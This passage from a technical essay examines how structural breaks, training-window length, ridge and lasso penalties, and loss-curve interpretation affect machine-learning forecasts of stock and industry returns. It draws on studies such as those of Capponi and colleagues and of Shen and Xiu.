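Break dates are also hard to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 5,000 samples for each of several kinds of break. The average estimated date was observation 16 when a small break came after observation 25 of 100, and observation 62 when a large break came after observation 75. Plugging such estimates into the bias-variance formula generally gave slightly worse forecasts than discarding the data before the estimated break. For small breaks, it was best to train the same model on many windows and average the forecasts, without estimating a date. When only the variance of the noise changed, using the full history generally worked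 best. The simulated series were much more predictable than returns, so breaks in a relation that predicts returns should be even harder to date.

### Choosing the model and the history together

Pesaran and Timmermann study how much history to use when training a given model. But a flexible model needs more data than a simple one, and the extra data may come from older market conditions that no longer apply. Capponi and colleagues call this the nonstationarity-complexity tradeoff.

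They consider a model $\hat f$ chosen from a class $\mathcal F$, such as all linear functions, by minimising squared error over the last $k$ periods. The excess error of a forecast is the amount by which its expected squared error in the current period exceeds that of the best possible forecast. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess error of $\hat f$ is at most a constant times

$$A(\mathcal F) + M^2\left(R_k(\mathcal F) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n_k}\right) + M^2 D_k.$$

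Here $n_k$ is the number of training observations and $M$ is an upper limit on the size of returns and forecasts.

The term $A(\mathcal F)$ is the misspecification error, the excess error of the best model in the class. A more flexible class reduces it. The terms in brackets measure statistical uncertainty. $R_k(\mathcal F)$ is larger when the class can fit random noise more closely, and a longer history reduces it. For a linear model with $d$ features, it is at most proportional to $d/n_k$.

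The final term accounts for non-stationarity. It depends on the total variation distance between two periods' distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This distance is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that don't overlap. If the chance of a daily fall of more than 3% was 1% in an old period and is 5% now, the distance is at least 0.04. In the bound, $D_k$ is the largest distance between the current period and any period in the training window, so adding older periods can raise this term but never lower it.

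Total variation also counts changes that don't affect the best forecast. If returns are normally distributed around zero and their volatility doubles, the total variation distance is about 0.32, but the best forecast is still zero. In an appendix, Capponi and colleagues prove a more detailed bound that replaces this distance with the squared change in the best forecast plus a measure of covariate shift. A change in volatility alone increases neither term.

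A better algorithm cannot always avoid the error caused by a change in the market. Suppose a feature takes an unusual value on 5% of days. In the training data, the return on those days was always zero. In the current period it is either +1 or −1, in units of the largest possible return. The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same forecasts. In at least one case, the forecast for the unusual days is wrong by 1 or more, which adds at least 0.05 to the average squared error. Capponi and colleagues use this construction to prove that if the distributions can differ by a distance $V$, every method has a worst-case error of at least $V/4$. Returns that jump from zero to their maximum size are an extreme case, so the result doesn't show how much error an ordinary market change causes.

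The proofs assume that data from different periods are independent. Capponi and colleagues allow for an unobserved state of the economy that links the periods, but they still assume that the data are independent once that state is known.

### A slowly drifting slope

Capponi and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with one feature $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one observation per period. The best forecast is

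$$f_t^*(x) = c_t x + \gamma\sin(2\pi x).$$

The slope $c_t$ changes by $\eta$ each period, while the wave's height stays at $\gamma$. A linear model cannot represent the wave, so it always has a misspecification error of about $\gamma^2$. A kernel model can fit smooth curves, so it has no misspecification error, but its statistical uncertainty falls more slowly with the history length $k$, as $k^{-2/3}$ rather than $1/k$ for the linear model. For both models, non-stationarity adds an error of about $k\eta$.

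The best window is therefore about $\eta^{-1/2}$ periods for the linear model and $\eta^{-3/5}$ for the kernel model. The table shows the resulting bounds for $\gamma = 0.1$, with all constant factors set to one.

| Change in slope per period | Linear: best window | Linear: error bound | Kernel: best window | Kernel: error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.030 | 250 | 0.050 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 4,000 | 0.008 |

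The linear model has the lower error bound when the slope drifts quickly, and the kernel model does when the slope drifts slowly. Keeping the kernel model's 4,000-period window in the fast-drifting market would raise the non-stationarity term to about 0.4, far more than either model's error bound with a suitable window.

These windows are probably too short. The slope drifts gradually, and the appendix's bound depends on the square of the change, so the drift adds an error of about $(k\eta)^2$ instead of $k\eta$. With a drift of 0.0001 per period, the best windows become about 460 periods for the linear model and 1,000 for the kernel model, at least four times as long as in the table. The squared error also matches the formula for outdated coefficients, in which a small change adds very little error.

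### Forecasting 17 industries

Capponi and colleagues test these ideas by forecasting the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016. The models use 129 features, including economic indicators, the previous day's industry returns, and the returns of portfolios that group stocks by characteristics such as size.

One study compares ridge regression trained on the last 64 months of data with random forests, which average many decision trees, trained on either the last 64 months or all history. In 1994, 1996, 2003 and some other years, the 64-month forest beat the full-history forest in at least half of the industries. During each of the three recessions in the sample, ridge regression beat the full-history forest in more than half of the industries.

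The 1990 recession is weak evidence about how much history to train on, though. The data begin in September 1987, so in 1990 "all history" was still shorter than 64 months, and both forests trained on the same period. Ridge regression's advantage that year must have come from the type of model.

Since the best combination varied, Capponi and colleagues developed a procedure that chooses both the model and its training window each month. Its candidates are linear models with several kinds of penalty and random forests, each trained on windows from one month up to the full history. The procedure reserves a fifth of the trading days in every month for validation, then compares the candidates in pairs:

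1. It calculates the average difference between the two models' squared errors over the last month of validation data, the last two months, and so on.
2. For each length, it estimates how much of that difference could be noise. Longer periods have less.
3. It checks whether the result for a long period disagrees with the results for shorter ones by more than noise can explain. If so, it treats the older data as outdated.
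4. It picks the length with the smallest combined cost of noise and outdated data, and the model with the lower error over that length wins.

A tournament selects one model by comparing models two at a time on the same days. Using the same days removes much of the noise from each comparison, because a market crash raises both models' errors at once.

The benchmarks include the same candidates chosen with a fixed amount of validation data, and a model that switches between two linear regressions. The table shows the average out-of-sample R² relative to a forecast of zero.

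| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 4.9% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| Fixed, last 32 months | 2.2% | 0.9% | 9.6% | −0.1% |
| Fixed, last 128 months | 4.1% | −3.1% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| Fixed, all history | 4.3% | −3.1% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Cross-validation, last 36 months | 3.5% | −0.9% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Two-regime model | −2.6% | −44.1% | 8.1% | −0.8% |

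Adaptive selection had the highest R² in every column, but it beat the best fixed method by only 0.6 percentage points overall, and by 0.2 points in both the 2001 recession and the financial crisis. The first two recessions cover only five and six months of forecasts, and industry returns move together, so chance could easily explain differences this small.

The larger gap in 1990 also rests on a small difference in data. The full history was then only 33 to 37 months long, so the 32-month window left out five months at most. From July 1990 onwards, the omitted months included October 1987, when the stock market crashed. The gap between 0.9% and −3.1% may reflect that one month more than the effect of outdated data in general.

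Overfitting is a likely explanation for the two-regime model's −44.1%. With 129 features and about 700 days of data, the earlier formula for estimation error gives a loss of about 23% for a single regression, even if the market never changes. The two-regime model estimates twice as many coefficients from the same days.

Capponi and colleagues also use the forecasts to build a portfolio that balances expected return against risk. They measure its performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the volatility of returns.

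| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Fixed, last 32 months | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Fixed, last 128 months | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Fixed, all history | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Cross-validation, last 36 months | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Two-regime model | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

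A simpler strategy buys industries with positive forecasts and bets against the rest in equal amounts. Under this strategy, adaptive selection loses almost all of its advantage, with a ratio of 0.359 compared with 0.354 for the best fixed method. Investing equally in all 17 industries gives a ratio of 0.239.

The study calculates each Sharpe ratio from the daily returns within a month and then averages across months, so its figures are not comparable with Sharpe ratios for a whole period. It also assumes trading costs of only 0.00016% of the amount traded. The risk-balanced portfolio trades about 12 times its own value each month, so at a rate of 0.05%, trading would cost about 7% of the portfolio's value a year.

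The study assigns 15 monthly figures, some of them portfolio returns, to every trading day of the corresponding month. Unless these figures are lagged, a forecast early in the month would use information from later in it. The results stop in 2016, so they don't cover the decade of market changes since then.

### When older data help

The same experiment gives evidence for using long histories. Among the fixed methods, choosing models on all past validation data gave nearly twice the overall R² of using the last 32 months, and it also performed best during the financial crisis. Capponi and colleagues suggest that crisis data are so noisy that a longer record gives a steadier comparison between models, and that an earlier crisis may resemble the current one more closely than the calm months just before it.

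QuantPedia's *Does More History Help?* (2026) examines the question with a hidden Markov model, which assumes the market moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical conditions. The model has four states and uses five weekly features: the level of volatility, its recent change, the market's fall from its one-year peak, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, and the performance of defensive industries relative to cyclical ones. QuantPedia trained four versions on data starting in 1970, 1980, 1990 or 2000 and ending in 2009, and tested them on data from 2010–2023.

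The best length of training history depended on how the models were judged. Models trained on shorter histories scored better on likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the new data, even though they failed to capture crises. The model trained on data from 1970 onward did best when QuantPedia judged the models on how stable their states were, whether the states made economic sense, and how well investment strategies based on them performed.

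A model with a high likelihood can still produce poor investment results, plausibly because likelihood measures fit across all weeks, and ordinary weeks far outnumber crisis weeks. A model trained on recent data can score well by describing ordinary conditions closely, even if its training data includes too few crises for it to identify the next one. An investment strategy's results depend more on identifying crises, because it can gain or lose much of its money in those few weeks.

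QuantPedia deliberately chose features that behave similarly across decades, which also favours using a long history. A 40% fall from the market's peak means the same thing in 1974 as in 2008, so the older example still helps to identify a crisis. It may not help to predict the return that follows, because the relation between features and returns can change even when the features behave as before.

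## When an L2 penalty helps and when it cannot

An L2 penalty shrinks a model's coefficients and therefore its forecasts. This works well against fitted noise but poorly against a change in the market, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients that still hold along with those that no longer do.

### How ridge regression shrinks coefficients

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

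$$\frac{1}{n}\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2,$$

where $y$ is the list of training returns, $X$ is the table of features and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\hat\beta_\lambda = (X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives least squares. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that the matrix in brackets is invertible for any positive $\lambda$, even when there are more features than observations, so ridge regression always has a single solution.

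The penalty does not shrink everything equally. A singular value decomposition rewrites the features as uncorrelated combinations, or directions. If $d_j^2$ is the variance of the training data along direction $j$, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient in that direction by

$$\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}.$$

Suppose two features are a stock's return over the past 12 months and over the past 11 months, each scaled to a variance of one, with a correlation of 0.98. The variance is 1.98 along the direction in which they move together and 0.02 along the direction in which they differ. With $\lambda = 0.1$, ridge keeps 95% of the least-squares coefficient along the first direction and 17% along the second. Because the features differ so little, the least-squares coefficient along the second direction has 99 times the sampling variance of the first. Ridge therefore shrinks most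 where the estimate is noisiest. If the two features were identical, ridge would give them equal coefficients, according to *Ridge Regularization* (2020).

The sum of these factors is the model's effective degrees of freedom:

$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}.$$

The effective degrees of freedom equal the number of features $p$ when there is no penalty and fall towards zero as $\lambda$ grows. The two momentum features above have 1.12 effective degrees of freedom instead of 2. *Sharper Bounds for Regularized Data Fitting* (2016) calls this quantity the statistical dimension, another common name for it.

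In neural networks the L2 penalty usually goes by the name of weight decay. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights $w$ at each step by

$$w \leftarrow (1-2\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\nabla L(w),$$

so every weight first loses a small fixed fraction of its size. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight that the data did not push in either direction would halve in about 35,000 steps. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales the gradient of each weight and would rescale the penalty too. Decoupled weight decay avoids this by shrinking the weights separately, and *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes its combination with Adam as the state of the art.

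### The best penalty in a stable market

With uncorrelated features of equal variance, ridge regression multiplies every coefficient by about the same factor, $c = 1/(1+\lambda)$. This reduces the variance of the forecasts but adds bias, because the model now captures only a fraction $c$ of the true relation. The loss above the noise floor is approximately

$$(1-c)^2\|\beta\|^2 + c^2\,\frac{\sigma^2p}{n}.$$

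Setting the derivative to zero and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{p/n}{\text{SNR}}, \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{\|\beta\|^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The best penalty is heavier when there are more features per observation or when the signal is weaker. Dobriban and Wager (2015) prove in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* that the formula for the best penalty is the same for correlated features when the number of features $p$ and the number of observations $n$ are both large. They assume that each feature has a small, independent random effect on the outcome and that new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

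In the running example of 50 features, 5,000 observations and a true R² of 0.4%, $\lambda^*$ is about 2.5. This penalty shrinks each coefficient to about 29% of its size, so the 50 features have about 14 effective degrees of freedom. The variance term is multiplied by the square of 29%, so it falls from 1.0% of the variance of returns to 0.08%. The added bias increases the error by 0.20% of the variance of returns. The out-of-sample R² rises from −0.6% to about 0.1%, while the in-sample R² falls from 1.4% to 0.7%.

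| Independent observations | Best λ | Share of coefficients kept | R², least squares | R², ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 7% | −4.8% | 0.03% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 29% | −0.6% | 0.11% |
| 12,500 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.0% | 0.20% |
| 25,000 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.2% | 0.27% |
| 50,000 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.3% | 0.32% |

At the best penalty, the out-of-sample R² is roughly the true R² multiplied by the share of the coefficients' size that ridge keeps. It is therefore always positive, but tiny when there is little data. If the true R² were 90%, the best $\lambda$ for 5,000 observations would be about 0.001, and the penalty would make almost no difference.

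Setting $\lambda$ too high does much less harm than setting it too low. With 5,000 observations, any penalty above about 0.75 beats the zero forecast on average. A far too heavy penalty only brings the forecasts close to zero, but fitted noise remains in them when the penalty is far too light.

### Ridge and lasso with weak signals

The lasso is the main alternative to ridge regression. It penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of their squares. When features are uncorrelated, this shrinks every coefficient by the same amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero, so the lasso also selects features.

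*Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* (Shen and Xiu, 2025) proves that when the signal is so weak that, in large samples, the zero forecast is almost as good as the best possible forecast, ridge regression with a suitable penalty still does slightly better than zero, while the lasso does not at any penalty. In the running example, a typical true coefficient is about 0.009, but the standard error of each estimate is about 0.014. This makes selection difficult, because the lasso keeps the largest estimates and many of them are large by luck.

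Under the same theory, the best out-of-sample R² that ridge can achieve with uncorrelated features of equal variance is approximately $n/p$ times the square of the true R². Halving the true R² therefore reduces the achievable R² to a quarter of its value.

Shen and Xiu check these results in 1,000 simulated samples, each with 500 observations and 300 features. They choose the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly withholds part of the training data and scores the model on it. With a true R² of 5%, ridge beats the zero forecast in at least three quarters of the samples, whether about 20% or 80% of the features matter. When 20% matter, the lasso reduces to the zero forecast in 360 samples and beats it in fewer than half. With the same share of useful features but a true R² of 50%, both methods comfortably beat the zero forecast and the lasso has the lower error, so the lasso's weakness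 at 5% comes from the weak signal.

Other methods show a similar split. When the true R² is 5%, random forests usually beat the zero forecast but boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, do not. The forests use all 300 features on average, and the boosted trees use about 28. Neural networks usually beat zero with an L2 penalty but do noticeably worse with a lasso-style one. Shen and Xiu switch off early stopping in these simulations because it keeps the weights small, much as an L2 penalty does.

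They then apply the methods to six economic datasets. The table gives out-of-sample R² in percent.

| Quantity to predict | Ridge | Lasso | Random forest | Boosted trees | Network, L2 | Network, lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stock market return, yearly | 0.80 | −12.19 | 1.30 | −14.21 | 1.41 | −10.31 |
| US individual stock returns, monthly | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
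| US industrial production | 3.49 | 3.69 | 9.08 | 1.11 | 7.09 | 5.39 |
| Economic growth across countries | 6.58 | −14.58 | 9.03 | 1.28 | 4.00 | 1.92 |
| Murder rates across US states | 0.48 | −1.01 | −1.75 | −5.07 | 0.49 | −6.77 |
| Court rulings on seized property | 1.89 | −3.43 | 2.86 | −6.45 | 1.11 | −1.73 |

The baseline is zero for individual stocks and the historical mean for the market. For industrial production it is a forecast from past values, and for the court rulings it is a regression on two basic facts about the cases.

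Ridge scores above zero in all six rows and beats the lasso in five. The market result comes from only 57 yearly forecasts, too few to distinguish 0.8% from zero. The stock result is more informative because it covers an average of more than 6,200 stocks a month from 1987 to 2021. The lasso also beats the zero forecast on these stocks, so at least some of the 920 features are probably stronger than the theory assumes. Least squares scores −1.25% on the same stocks and −81% on the market.

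### When one of two features reverses

All these results on the best penalty assume that the relation between features and returns stays the same. Suppose instead that two uncorrelated features, each with a variance of one, both have a coefficient of 0.05 during training, and that afterwards the first coefficient stays at 0.05 but the second becomes −0.05. Suppose also that the training data are unlimited, so the model learns both training coefficients without estimation error.

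Ridge regression multiplies both coefficients by the same factor $c$. On later data, the model's loss minus that of the zero forecast is

$$(0.05c-0.05)^2 + (0.05c+0.05)^2 - 2(0.05)^2 = 0.005c^2.$$

This is positive for every $c$ above zero, so the best any penalty can do is remove the forecast altogether. A model that kept the first feature at full size and dropped the second would reduce the loss by 0.0025. If returns have a variance of one, that is an R² of 0.25%.

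| Model | R², same-period holdout | R², later-period holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, no penalty | 0.50% | −0.50% |
| Both features, coefficients halved | 0.38% | −0.13% |
| Both features, penalty so heavy that the forecast is zero | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| First feature only | 0.25% | 0.25% |

A researcher who chose the model using data from the training period would pick the one in the first row, which predicts later data worst. The factor $d_j^2/(d_j^2+\lambda)$ depends only on the strength of the penalty and the variance of the features, which is the same for these two. It does not measure whether a coefficient is stable.

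Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, give an identity that shows the problem more generally. Let $g$ be the overall size of the forecasts relative to that of the returns, and let $a$ be the correlation between the two, calculated without subtracting their averages. For a single set of forecasts, the out-of-sample R² relative to zero is

$$R^2 = 2ag - g^2.$$

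Multiplying all forecasts by a constant changes $g$ but not $a$. R² is highest when $g = a$, where it equals $a^2$. In the two-feature example, the later correlation is zero, so no rescaling can make R² positive.

Forecasts can score badly largely because they are too large, as Song and Ding's forecasts of daily US stock returns show. On data from 2022–2024, their neural networks' R² was 20 to 103 percentage points lower than that of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. When they multiplied each model's forecasts by a constant fitted on the preceding 12 months, every gap fell below 0.015 percentage points. Almost all of the improvement came from shrinking the forecasts towards zero. Song and Ding conclude that the networks did worse because their forecasts were too large, not because they were less well aligned with returns, but any two sets of forecasts have similar R² when both are nearly zero.

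Ridge regression can reduce the damage from drift in one case, when the drifting coefficient belongs to a direction with little variance. In one of Song and Ding's simulations, a single coefficient drifts steadily while the others stay fixed. When the drifting feature has a variance of 1, lengthening the training window from 16 to 256 observations lowers ridge's R² from 0.57 to −2.37. When the variance is 0.004, the same change raises R² from 0.60 to 0.67. Song and Ding credit the penalty, which shrinks coefficients most in low-variance directions. But even without a penalty, the same coefficient error would add only 1/250 as much squared error at the lower variance, so most of the difference probably comes from the variance itself.

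### The best penalty after the market changes

Shrinkage does help when every coefficient weakens by the same proportion. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best factor for later data is approximately

$$c = \frac{\beta_{\text{train}}^\top\beta_{\text{later}}}{\|\beta_{\text{train}}\|^2 + \sigma^2p/n}.$$

If all coefficients halve, the numerator halves and so does the best $c$. The table applies this to the running example with 5,000 observations.

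| Coefficients after training | R², no penalty | R², best λ for the old market | R², best λ for the new market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.6% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Down by a quarter | −0.8% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Halved | −1.0% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Zero | −1.4% | −0.11% | 0.00% |
| Reversed in sign | −2.2% | −0.34% | 0.00% |

The penalty improves the score in every row, including those where the old relation no longer holds. It mainly removes fitted noise, but it also makes all forecasts smaller, so wrong ones add less error. A higher score after adding a penalty therefore does not prove that overfitting was the only problem. The penalty also does not restore any skill in the last two rows, where the best possible result is to match the zero forecast.

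If the later coefficients are much larger than the old ones, the formula gives a $c$ above one, so the model should enlarge its coefficients, which requires a negative $\lambda$. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, work out when this happens for correlated features and for models with more features than observations. With twice as many observations as features, the best penalty could never be negative without a shift, but it is negative in one of their examples, where the noise is very low and every coefficient doubles after training.

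A negative penalty is unlikely to be best for return forecasts. In the running example, the coefficients would have to be about 3.5 times as large before it became best, which would raise the true R² from 0.4% to nearly 5%.

Patil and colleagues also find that, under covariate shift, the best penalty remains $(p/n)/\text{SNR}$ however the distribution of the features changes, provided the signal is spread randomly and evenly over the features. A researcher could then tune the penalty on old data despite the shift. But the best penalty can change when the signal is concentrated in particular directions. In a test on images of handwritten digits, they removed some digits from the test data but not from the training data. The best penalty fell from 1.03 with all digits present to zero with two missing, and to −0.48 with three missing.

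Patil and colleagues also prove that with the best possible penalty, having more training observations per feature does not increase the expected loss, even after an arbitrary change in the relation between the features and the target. But finding that penalty requires knowing the later distribution, and they do not address how to choose it from the data available beforehand.

### Why tuning on one period can fail in the next

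In practice nobody knows the signal-to-noise ratio, so researchers try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. Shen and Xiu prove that cross-validation finds the best ridge penalty even when signals are weak. Their proof assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution, but market data can violate both conditions.

Even in a stable market, a validation period of ordinary length contains little information about the best penalty. In the running example, the best ridge model has an expected R² of 0.11%. On 1,000 new observations, about four years of daily data, the measured R² has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The best model would predict worse than the zero forecast almost a third of the time, and a researcher might then choose a penalty that is far too heavy. The expected R² would be two standard errors above zero only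 with about 14,000 observations, or more than fifty years of daily data.

A change in the market adds a different error. If the validation years come before the change, the validation loss measures how well each penalty suits the old coefficients. In the two-feature example, with unlimited validation data from the training period, the loss would be lowest with no penalty, although an infinite penalty would be best after the change. Validating on data from after the change would reveal this, but a single $\lambda$ still could not keep one feature while dropping the other.

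Song and Ding test ridge regression on 17 US industries, and their results suggest that a penalty matters most when the training history is short. They compare a fixed penalty of 1 with one tuned on recent data, usually 100 or 10,000.

| Training history | R², penalty of 1 | R², tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Last 16 months | −9% | 35% |
| Last 64 months | 33% | 37% |
| All history | 34% | 36% |

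With 129 features and only about 340 trading days in 16 months, a light penalty leaves a large estimation error, and tuning the penalty removes most of it. But the R² values are hard to believe. Capponi and colleagues reached only 4.9% on the same industries and dates, and a daily R² above 30% suggests that the features included information from the day being forecast. That would make the signal artificially strong, so the table is weak evidence about how much tuning helps in real return forecasts.

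### When a penalty wipes out a neural network

A heavy ridge penalty makes a linear forecast small, but never exactly zero. A deep network with an L2 penalty can instead end up giving every stock the same output. A user describes this problem in *L2 regularization in MLPs and noisy domains*, a post on the forum of Numerai, a hedge fund that runs a forecasting tournament on disguised stock market data. The user's networks often gave every stock an output close to 0.5, and the weights in the penalised layers were all close to zero. This happened more often as the user added layers.

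Removing the penalty always stopped the collapse but roughly halved the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The user had started with a penalty of 0.01, the default in the Keras software library. Reducing the penalty a hundredfold prevented the collapse in one configuration, but performance dropped sharply. Higher learning rates and smaller batches of training examples seemed to make the collapse more frequent. This is one person's anecdote, reported without code or a count of the runs.

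A small calculation shows how depth could cause it. Suppose a feature and the return both have a variance of one and a covariance of 0.05. Ridge regression gives a coefficient of $0.05/(1+\lambda)$, which is positive for any penalty. Now replace the coefficient with a product of two weights, $m = w_1w_2$, as in a two-layer network without nonlinearities, and penalise $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. For a given product, this penalty is smallest when the weights have equal size, and it then equals $2\lambda|m|$. The network therefore minimises

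$$m^2 - 2(0.05)m + 2\lambda|m|,$$

and the solution is $m = 0.05-\lambda$, or exactly zero if $\lambda$ is 0.05 or more. The L2 penalty on the weights has become a lasso penalty on their product.

With three layers, the smallest penalty is $3\lambda|m|^{2/3}$. Near zero, this rises faster than the benefit from fitting the signal, so zero is a local minimum for any positive $\lambda$. Training that starts with small weights can get stuck there. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.007, zero is also the best solution overall. At the Keras default of 0.01, a two-layer network would still produce a useful forecast, but a three-layer network would not. These thresholds depend on how the data are scaled, so they may not apply to Numerai's data.

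*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) proves that, for linear networks of any depth, zero is often a bad local minimum under weight decay. Standard initializations leave the network stuck there when the signal is weak, whereas linear regression never gets stuck. For networks with one hidden layer, *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves that some settings make zero weights the only optimal solution once the network is wide enough.

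When returns are barely predictable, a constant forecast near the average return has a squared error close to the best achievable, so the training curve may look normal even after the forecasts have collapsed to a constant. Checking the spread of the forecasts reveals the collapse immediately.

### Dropout, lasso and penalties on instability

Dropout is another common way to limit overfitting in neural networks. At each training step it switches off a random share of the network's units. In linear regression, dropping each feature with probability $q$, and scaling up the remaining ones to compensate, adds on average

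$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j \beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

to the loss. For features with a variance of one, this is a ridge penalty with $\lambda = q/(1-q)$, so dropping half of them has the same average effect as $\lambda = 1$. The equivalence isn't exact in deeper networks. But dropout, too, treats a stable feature and an unstable one alike if they look the same in the training data.

The lasso can drop features entirely, and the two-feature example requires dropping one. But both training coefficients in that example are 0.05, so the lasso either keeps both features or drops both.

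A more direct approach is to penalise features whose coefficients vary over time. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, divide the training data into periods and minimise

$$\text{average squared error} + \gamma\sum_j w_j|\beta_j|.$$

In the simplest version, $w_j$ measures how much feature $j$'s own regression coefficient varies between periods, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the second feature in the example had a coefficient of 0.10 in the first half of the training data and zero in the second half, which averages to 0.05. Its weight $w_2$ would be 0.05, while $w_1$ would be zero. At $\gamma = 2$, the model would drop the second feature and would not shrink the first feature's coefficient. If the second coefficient had been 0.05 in both halves and changed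 sign only after the training period, both weights would be zero and the penalty would have no effect.

Correlated features make the problem harder, because a coefficient may be stable only when the regression includes certain other features. Gu, Fang and colleagues prove that deciding whether any group of features has the same nonzero coefficients in two periods is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case quickly once there are many features. Their method searches only small groups, with at most two features each in their main tests.

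They report more robust predictions than earlier methods on the daily returns of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group. The 800 days of data begin in August 2018, with two training periods of 100 days each and four later test periods. But the inputs include other stocks' same-day returns, which an investor would not have known in advance. The test therefore shows that the method can find stable relations between stocks, but not whether it can forecast returns.

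Weak signals also make instability hard to measure, because a researcher has to estimate it from the same noisy returns. In the running example, a typical coefficient is about 0.009. Splitting the 5,000 observations into two halves gives each estimate a standard error of 0.02. If the coefficient reversed completely between the halves, it would change by 0.018, which is less than the measured change's standard error of 0.028.

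## Reading training and validation loss by epoch and by date

Training software usually plots the training and validation loss after each epoch. With return forecasts, these two curves rarely show why a model fails, because overfitting, a change in the market and a programming error can each leave the validation curve flat. A third curve showing the loss on data from another period, and a plot of the loss by date, help narrow down the cause.

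### Why the validation curve is almost flat

Suppose returns have a variance of 1 and a true R² of 0.4%. Always forecasting zero gives an average squared error of 1, and the best possible model gives 0.996. On a chart 10 centimetres tall with an axis from 0 to 1, perfect training would lower the validation curve by 0.4 millimetres.

Chance moves the whole validation curve by more than the entire gain from perfect forecasting. If returns are normally distributed with unit variance, a squared return has a variance of 2, so the average loss over 10,000 independent validation returns has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/10{,}000}$, or about 0.014, which is more than three times that gain. The curve can still look smooth because every epoch uses the same 10,000 returns, so chance variation in them raises or lowers the loss at all epochs together.

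Most of this noise cancels when the researcher subtracts the zero forecast's loss on the same returns. For a forecast $f$, the difference is

$$(r-f)^2 - r^2 = f^2 - 2rf,$$

which no longer contains the large term $r^2$. If $f$ is the best possible forecast, with a variance of 0.004, the average difference has a standard error of about $2\sqrt{0.004/10{,}000}$, or 0.0013. The gain of 0.004 is then about three standard errors instead of 0.3. It is therefore much better to plot this difference, or the equivalent out-of-sample R², than the raw loss. Even so, 10,000 independent daily returns on a single index would take forty years to collect.

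Zhang and Li (2026), in *KiT*, publish loss curves for three networks trained on 3 billion price records from US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. After 50,000 training updates, the losses were:

| Parameters | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 31 million | 1.183 | 1.577 |
| 101 million | 1.157 | 1.575 |
| 284 million | 1.121 | 1.568 |

The validation curves reached a similar level by about 30,000 updates. Going from the smallest network to the largest lowered the training loss by 0.062 but the validation loss by only 0.009. Overfitting could explain the smaller drop in validation loss, but so could a change in the market, since the training data end in 2023 and the validation data cover 2024 and 2025.

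The gap of about 0.4 between the two columns is even harder to interpret, because the training figure averages the last 1,000 updates, while the validation figure gives equal weight to seven timescales, from one minute to one day. Both figures also cover five quantities, including trading volume, so they are poor measures of how well the networks predict returns in particular. On data from January to April 2026, each increase in network size still raised the rank correlation between forecast and actual returns by about 2% in relative terms, to 0.057 for the largest network.

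### What a plateau can mean

A loss curve can level off close to the baseline while still above the noise floor, because there are too few observations to learn the rest of the signal. In the running example of 50 features and 5,000 observations, the best ridge regression has an expected loss of about 0.999, and the floor is 0.996. Nobody knows the true R² of real returns, so we can't draw the floor on their chart.

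The model may also have collapsed to a constant. In *From Index to Equity*, Coolsaet, Gallardo and Gao (2026) trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict whether stocks in Toronto would rise between the opening and the close. It did not improve after the first epoch, and its loss of 0.6942 was slightly worse than the 0.6931 it would have scored by giving every stock a 50% chance of rising. It had the highest test accuracy of the five models, 66.7%, but only because it never predicted a rise and stocks failed to rise two thirds of the time.

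Training the network first on the market index lowered the loss to 0.6404, which Coolsaet and colleagues attribute to patterns learned from the index. If that is the test loss, a constant forecast of a 33% chance of a rise, matching the actual share of rises, would have had a slightly lower loss of 0.637. When the network predicted a rise, it was right 33% of the time, no better than picking stocks at random.

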